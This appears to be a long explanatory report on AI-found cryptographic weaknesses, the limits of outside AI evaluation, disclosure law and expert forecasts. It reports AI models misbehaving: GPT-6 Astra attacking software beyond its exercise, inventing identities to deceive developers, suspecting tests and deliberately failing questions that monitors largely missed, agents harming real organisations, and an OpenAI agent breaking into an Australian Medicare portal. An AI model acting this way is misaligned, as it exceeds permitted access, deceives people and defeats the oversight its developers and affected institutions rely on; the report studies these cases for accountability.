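The NSA (2026) wrote that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told operators of military, intelligence and other national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

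In a joint statement with the national cyber director's office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, also published by the NSA, the agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The two statements are compatible, because a flaw can be serious without being easy to exploit today, and the joint wording doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one later. But the joint statement is hard to act on because it doesn't indicate whether a bank has months or years to prepare.

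That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice and called for migration "as soon as possible", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

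The government was already pushing for this migration before the announcement. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on post-quantum cryptography, and at the start of October the NSA (2026) announced measures to carry it out. But the new statements changed some companies' plans. Prince moved Cloudflare's deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aimed to protect most critical systems by the end of March, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Cloudflare's decision to bring its own work forward by two years is better evidence that the briefing alarmed Prince than his public warnings are, since the company sells security services.

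### What the press and the companies added

A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, but would not name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The Financial Times then reported that unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Financial Times is also usually cited for the claim that the discovery doesn't affect RSA. The agencies had said neither of these things on December 2.

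Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the first set of findings on December 5. According to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), they disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The table compares the two sets, which some early coverage confused with each other.

| | Anthropic's lattice result | The discoveries behind the NSA warning |
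|---|---|---|
| First announced | November 30 | December 2 |
| Found by | Unreleased Claude models | Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| Systems affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at impractically large sizes | "Some" systems in use, which the agencies did not name |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, an impossibly large one | Apparently not, according to Mozilla |
| Method | Published | Withheld |

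Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that it understood there had been a substantial advance in "classical" cryptanalysis (attacks that run on ordinary computers) against at least one system. It also said that nobody had shared the findings with it, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

The December 2 statements left out which algorithms were affected, which models had found the weaknesses, how much time or computing power an attack would take, and when the details would become public. The companies' later statement partly identified those models. Outsiders can't judge how severe the weaknesses are without knowing the time and computing power an attack needs. A method that takes a year on the world's largest computers would interest intelligence agencies, while one that takes a day on rented machines would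 interest criminals too.

### Markets and experts

The week's warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets, Faisal wrote. Cryptocurrency owners authorise payments with digital signatures, so anyone who could forge them could spend other people's coins. Before Anthropic published its papers, Kobeissi had tried to calm investors by posting that the lattice result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The crypto exchange Coinbase agreed that the result posed no immediate threat to either currency, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Neither statement covered the discoveries that the NSA announced afterwards.

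Experts differed, mostly in emphasis, about how alarming the NSA's announcement was. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the Journal that such a statement was "not business as usual" for the NSA. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the agency's statement.

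Investors also disagreed about what the warning meant for lattices. Nic Carter, a partner at Castle Island Ventures, noted that the NSA still recommended lattice-based standards two days after Anthropic's papers, and took this as a rebuke to people who had declared those standards dead. The NSA's advice was sound on the published evidence, because the review group had warned that waiting would prolong the use of systems that need far fewer quantum resources to break. The group also recommended hybrids, which combine two kinds of cryptography so that an attacker has to break both.

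### Disclosure when repairs take years

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can repair it before publishing the details, usually waiting until a fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives vendors 90 days. The delay keeps attackers from learning about a flaw first, and the deadline pressures vendors who would otherwise leave it unrepaired.

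By Prince's account, the researchers followed the same principle here by giving the industry time to act before publication. But no single vendor can fix a flaw in a widely used cryptographic system. Browsers, websites, banks and equipment makers all have to change, and some devices have cryptographic keys built into hardware that nobody can update. American and British authorities want to complete the move to post-quantum systems by the start of 2031, while the June order gives US agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

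The companies probably can't keep the secret until 2031. If their models found the weaknesses, other developers' models may find them too. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only months on cyber tasks, and the lag in mathematics would have to be several times longer for the secret to last that long. The companies therefore have to choose between publishing before everyone is ready and risking that an attacker finds the method while most users still don't know which systems to replace first.

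Repairing a flaw can also reveal it. In 2017 researchers privately reported Meltdown and Spectre, two serious weaknesses in computer processors, and the companies involved planned to announce them on January 9, 2018. Outsiders began to work out the problem from changes to Linux, whose code is public, and the companies disclosed them six days early.

Something similar may have begun on December 3. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15, 2027, the browser would stop trusting keys of one elliptic-curve type, P-256, when they belong to certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. According to Infobae, issuers that use such keys signed 27.5% of the new certificates counted in November, so Google is unlikely to have made the change without good reason. The announcement doesn't prove that P-256 is an affected system, because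 Google cited only "increased urgency", but attackers can read it too.

Mozilla's exclusion is harder to reconcile with coordinated disclosure, because Firefox's developers would have to make some of the repairs. They may need only a list of algorithms to phase out, with a date for each, which would reveal much less than the attack method.

### The agency that heard first

The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. These jobs conflict when the agency learns of a flaw in a system that both Americans and its foreign targets use. If it helps everyone fix the flaw, it loses a way to read its targets' messages, but if it keeps the flaw secret, Americans stay exposed.

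The US government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments and intelligence agencies compare a flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations with the harm it could do if someone else found it. They then decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret, and each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA takes part in the decisions and runs the secretariat. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm if others learn how to exploit it. The NSA had exploited a Windows flaw for years before hackers obtained and leaked its tool, which was then used in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

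The process fits the December case poorly, and the NSA's announcement doesn't mention it. The process governs what officials do with a flaw, but here companies found the weaknesses. They could publish them without the government's permission, since officials can't classify a discovery that the government neither owns nor controls. To keep the weaknesses secret, officials would have needed both companies to stay silent.

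The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. As of December 4, neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied the request, according to KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026). The request would have had no known legal force, but the NSA can designate a company's models as "covered" under the June order, so the companies might have seen some risk in refusing.

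A pause makes sense for defence, because fewer people would know the method while others repaired their systems. It would also help an agency that wanted to control which weaknesses the public heard about. KIberblick relays that the NSA had been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret. If the companies stopped looking and the NSA continued, the agency would have more of that control.

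The public warning is evidence that defence came first on the main question, because it also encourages foreign governments to upgrade. But the warning would not stop the NSA from using a new method on messages it had already stored. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that American intelligence agencies, like others, collect encrypted data they hope to read later. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used these discoveries this way.

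The NSA's double role leads some people to suspect that it knew more than it disclosed. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) argues that the agency may have known of a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves for over a decade and warned the public only once AI could find it. He notes that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms, kept a larger curve and restored RSA. The NSA said at the time that it did so because quantum computers were advancing and some older systems would remain in use longer than planned. Wang finds this unconvincing because a quantum computer would threaten RSA too. But his evidence is circumstantial, and the agency's explanation could still be true. Settling the question would require the NSA's records, because the companies can eventually show only what they found and when they reported it.

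## What outside evaluators can still measure

Outsiders can test most frontier models to some extent. They could not test the cryptographic discoveries that the NSA announced in December 2026, because nobody had given them any material to examine. How much they learn about a model depends on when they get it, which version they get and what the developer lets them publish.

### How long models stay inside the company

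The table gives the earliest known date for each model inside its company and the date when the public could use it.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude | May 2022, according to an employee | March 2023 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, when Anthropic had planned a wide release | Never; a filtered successor, Fable 5, on June 9 | About 4 months to Fable 5 |
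| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026, at the latest | From September 3, 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026, at the latest | OpenAI shelved the October release | Unknown |
| Claude models behind the lattice papers | November 30, 2026, at the latest | None by early December | Unknown |

Companies seldom announce when their staff start using a model, so the true delays may be longer.

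Safety work and limited computing capacity account for much of the waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored all use of the model with tools, and required alignment tests before staff could use it. It also limited access to a smaller group at first. These steps could easily take a month even if OpenAI had no wish to hide the model.

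Secrecy explains why the table has so many gaps. The card's chapter on internal deployment doesn't include the date staff began using Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the full delay. The table also omits models that companies have never mentioned, which may be the ones they held back longest. Because those models are missing, the apparent fall from ten months to 27 days isn't good evidence that delays are getting shorter.

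### Astra with and without its filters

The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but UK AISI tested a pre-launch version with the safety classifiers switched off. The institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model could not actually reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the responses to its commands.

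GPT-6 Astra often attacked software that was not part of the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

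The system card gives a lower figure for what seems to be an earlier round of the same evaluation. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The two publications may count different things, and UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared. Another laboratory can't rerun the test to find out why the figures differ, as it normally could, because the filters on the public version should block the attacks.

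OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. Its launch announcement reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* noted that the announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them. Both sets of results could be right, since the set-ups differed, but someone who read only the announcement would have been misled.

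UK AISI's result also has a weakness. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network.

The difference between versions came up again on December 1, when UK AISI published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This result puts the true success rate under these conditions above about 74%, with 95% confidence.

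OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about someone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights. Officials deciding on a release need to know about that risk too.

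The institute also published the weaknesses of its test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, some of Windows' protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the models could have done better with more computing power or a human helper. Outsiders can't repeat the test, but they can use these details to judge how far its results generalise.

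### Who sets the terms

Developers usually choose their outside testers and decide what to give them. Four groups tested Astra under quite different conditions.

| Evaluator | What it had | Selected result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Pre-release version, classifiers off | Could solve much longer mathematics problems than Sol without written reasoning | Too little time to finish testing whether Astra's agents evade monitoring |
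| Apollo Research | Near-final version for three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | Astra often suspected a test |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and "helpful-only" versions, classifiers off | Its highest score yet on a virology test | Unsure whether Astra's best answer on evading DNA screening would work in practice |
| Irregular | Sealed environments without internet | 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved, against 34 for Sol | No successful attack on fully hardened targets |

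Apollo had three days to test Astra, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and could read the model's reasoning at high volume on only two of those days. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it might be in a test in about half of the samples. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

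Access to the raw reasoning matters more now that models can underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. An outside tester who sees only the answers has even less evidence. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in some long hacking tests.

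The card's sections on these four groups don't mention payment or who approved the wording. UK AISI gets its money from the British government, so it depends on OpenAI only for access. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. In August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. They may have removed nothing except trade secrets, but a reader can't tell. Readers have some protection when an evaluator publishes separately, as UK AISI did for Astra. The security company Irregular also published separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

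Funding also caused trouble for Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard math problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch revealed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems. The following April, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, since OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing, and the set of problems had also changed. But because of such differences, a launch-day score may be a poor guide to how the released product performs.

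In 2026 Epoch still relied mostly on models that outsiders could use, so it may have underestimated how far open models trail closed ones. METR had early access to some models, but in May it could say only that the tasks an early version of Mythos Preview could complete half the time were "at least 16 hours" long. It had too few longer tasks for a reliable estimate, and more access would not have fixed that.

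### Two scores for one model

The non-profit ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7% with one testing program and 99.9% with another.

Both programs, or "harnesses", pass the game to the model and return its moves, but they handle its memory differently. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model keeps only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

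| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in OpenAI's preferred conditions than with maximum reasoning in the standard ones. Its best score also cost less to reach, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

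Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own launch coverage made this mistake. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, but of 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI's memory features give customers who use them a better product, and the higher score, 99.9%, is the better guide to what that product can do. But it is a poor basis for comparing developers, and ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the harness carries forward. Readers could see the difference between the two scores only because ARC Prize, an independent organisation, ran both tests, labelled them and published the costs. It has promised to keep reporting both.

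### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose. It scores companies on 100 questions about how they built their models, what the models can do and how people use them, with one point for each question on which a company discloses enough. In 2023 the researchers looked for the answers in public documents. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which revealed information that had not been public.

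| Edition | Developers | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 |

Much of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from a change in the companies covered. Among the nine developers in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged about 22. The questions also changed between editions, so even the smaller fall is approximate. OpenAI and Meta became clearly less open by this measure, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

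DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all published model weights, yet each scored below OpenAI on the transparency index in 2025. Anyone could run their models, but the companies disclosed little about training data or how their models were used. Companies get credit for disclosing tests regardless of the tests' quality, so a company could score well on the index's safety questions by reporting a weak evaluation in full.

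### What the law lets developers leave out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to use any. The duty probably also applies to a release to selected partners, since the law covers giving any third party access unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

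The company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders therefore at least learn that something is missing. The company must also send the state's emergency-services office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request.

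New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law, including its rules on redactions, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

The European Union asks developers for more information but gives the public less. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to use independent evaluators in most cases and to give the AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models by the time it goes on the market. They may withhold parts of the report only if national-security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can remove commercial secrets from the summary, along with anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

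The national-security exception could matter if the US government classified a finding about an American model, because the developer might then have to withhold the finding from European regulators as well as the public.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would solve much of the problem with timing and versions, because they could see a model while staff were still using it privately and check whether the version a company submits for testing matches the one it sells. They could also talk to the people who trained the model.

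Evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn a lot but be unable to disclose it. American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks, and the law keeps most of their findings confidential. Embedded evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day, especially if the company pays them and can remove them. The arrangement would be more credible if someone other than the company chose the evaluators, and if they could publish their conclusions after giving the company a fixed period to fix problems.

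### Testing without letting the model out

Deep testing can endanger people outside the test. In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. It deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers, and it left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI wrote that two of these 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the others involved another laboratory's models. AISI's publication list includes an October account of changes to its testing security and a later account of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack.

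A sealed testing facility would prevent most such accidents and protect the model from theft, but it would make tests less realistic. Without internet access, testers can't measure what the model would do with online tools and information. If they simulate the internet, the model may detect the simulation. In April, UK AISI found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could identify the institute by name and infer who was operating it. Testers could reduce the problem by copying common tools and websites into the facility, but they would still have to report how often the model inferred that it might be in a test.

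### Publishing with the dangerous parts removed

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as ordinary users. They used two platforms to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four at first refused some requests or removed information, but each supplied usable material in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk. The GAO checked the plans with experts and called them largely viable.

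FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes that the companies didn't know about the GAO's tests. This was a strength, because the developers could not choose the testers, limit their time or prepare for their questions. But an undercover tester can examine only what is on public sale. The GAO measured how well the safeguards worked, while UK AISI measured what the models could do without them.

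The GAO's 61-page report, published on November 18, leaves out the prompts, the methods for getting past safeguards and the names of the platforms behind particular results. It still shows legislators that the safeguards failed and describes how the investigators checked the plans, without giving readers instructions to follow.

However, the omissions keep customers from knowing which product did worse, although the GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few for a fair ranking. Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The company questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search, a comparison the GAO had not run.

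The report also appeared about half a year after the tests, when newer models were on sale. OpenAI gave Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that no independent party had verified this. The GAO could confidentially give each company the prompts used on its models, repeat the tests after the fixes and publish only whether the fixes worked.

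Even a carefully edited report is no use if officials never release it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run by NIST found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said NIST withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. In 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, was reportedly told to stop publishing. The GAO works for Congress, so the administration could not give it the same order.

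## What the public and legislators could know, and when

Experts who forecast AI progress have usually underestimated it. Some of these errors arose because models were secret, but in several cases the experts misjudged public information.

### Forecasts and later results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median AI expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

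OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on December 11, before the survey closed. Known delays between a model's internal use and its release range from about one to ten months, so secrecy can't explain a five-year error. The error is also less striking than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and each of the four best earlier models had solved one of them, so GPT-5.2 needed only four more. But the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

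Hidden information better explains a surprise in July 2025, when an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20%, though under slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). Outsiders could not have known about the model. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the result surprised people inside the company too, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. More openness might therefore have helped forecasters only shortly before the contest.

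The institute's panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics that carried a prize of $1 million each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. An early success is consistent with a 60% forecast, and the model responsible probably didn't exist when the panel answered.

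The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and members of the public 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast. Panelists could not have seen METR's figure when the survey opened, but they could have read Anthropic's system card and UK AISI's test results.

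### What the public expects

Members of the public expected slower progress than experts did. Their median forecast for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The public's estimate of how important AI would be by 2040 had barely changed in nine months, while experts and superforecasters had raised theirs.

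These answers measure expectations, which are only a rough guide to what people know about current models. Most polls ask about attitudes instead. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Someone can hold either view without knowing whether a model on sale today can break into a company's network. A survey of knowledge would have to ask about specific abilities and compare the answers with test results.

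### The 722 manuscripts

People may credit OpenAI's unreleased model with more mathematics than outsiders can confirm. The company announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and a month later, on October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 other problems.

Some of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same share in late November. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

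| Claim | What outsiders can check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| About 156 results with Lean proofs | Every logical step, by computer | That the formal statement matches the original problem, until a mathematician compares them |
| About 216 results without complete Lean proofs | The written argument, if an expert has time | That the proof is correct, until an expert has checked it |
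| One prompt to one agent | Prompts for ten results | The other results |
| About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Nothing directly | The whole estimate |
| 372 successes from about 4,000 problems | The successes | The failures, which OpenAI hasn't published |

People outside OpenAI soon found errors in the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated one paper and two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

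Even a valid Lean proof may not support the paper that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. They found that the code was not a faithful translation, and that at one point the paper claims more than the code proves. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the theorem is sound, but the computer check does not verify the 166 pages a mathematician would read to understand it.

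Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to tell how capable the model is. The 372 successes are about 9% of the problems OpenAI tried, and OpenAI says the model fully solved only 63% of those 372. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The earlier problems may have been easier, but someone who had heard only the 45% figure could have thought the model about five times as reliable as the 9% figure suggests.

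Mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model, but they can't check how much human help or computing power the proofs required. A legislator would need to know this to judge the model's abilities. Sutherland treats the single-agent claim as unverified until others can repeat the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working to release the model responsibly but had given no date.

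### A claim without its proof

On September 9, OpenAI's models produced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 but gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. The committee accepted the Lean proof on November 10 and released the full text on November 25.

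Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, defend a short delay. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish its claim, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. But the committee concluded that a group reviewing such work should not set its own policy on secrecy, so it stopped withholding material until physicists could agree on one.

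*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official problem statement excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. The committee's experience supports checking a claim before publishing it, but it also supports delaying the announcement. OpenAI publicised its conclusion while critics could not read the argument.

Commercial rivalry explains the push into mathematics better than national security does. OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

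### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct most of what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

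| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
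| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| November 23 | The government gives the emails and messages to parliament | 157 |

OpenAI apparently failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He didn't cite security as a reason, and he admitted that the company should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information.

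Ordinary slowness is a plausible explanation. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia itself had reported 71% of its notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI gave notice faster than that, but sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

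Security helps explain the first few days of the government's delay. Until the portal went offline on the evening of September 15, publishing details of the flaw could have helped someone else exploit it. After that, the messages show concern about publicity as well as continuing checks for damage. On September 18 the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without "mutual agreement". Albanese later complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, but the public did not find out until two weeks after the government did.

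### What reaches legislators

Australian legislators got the emails because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

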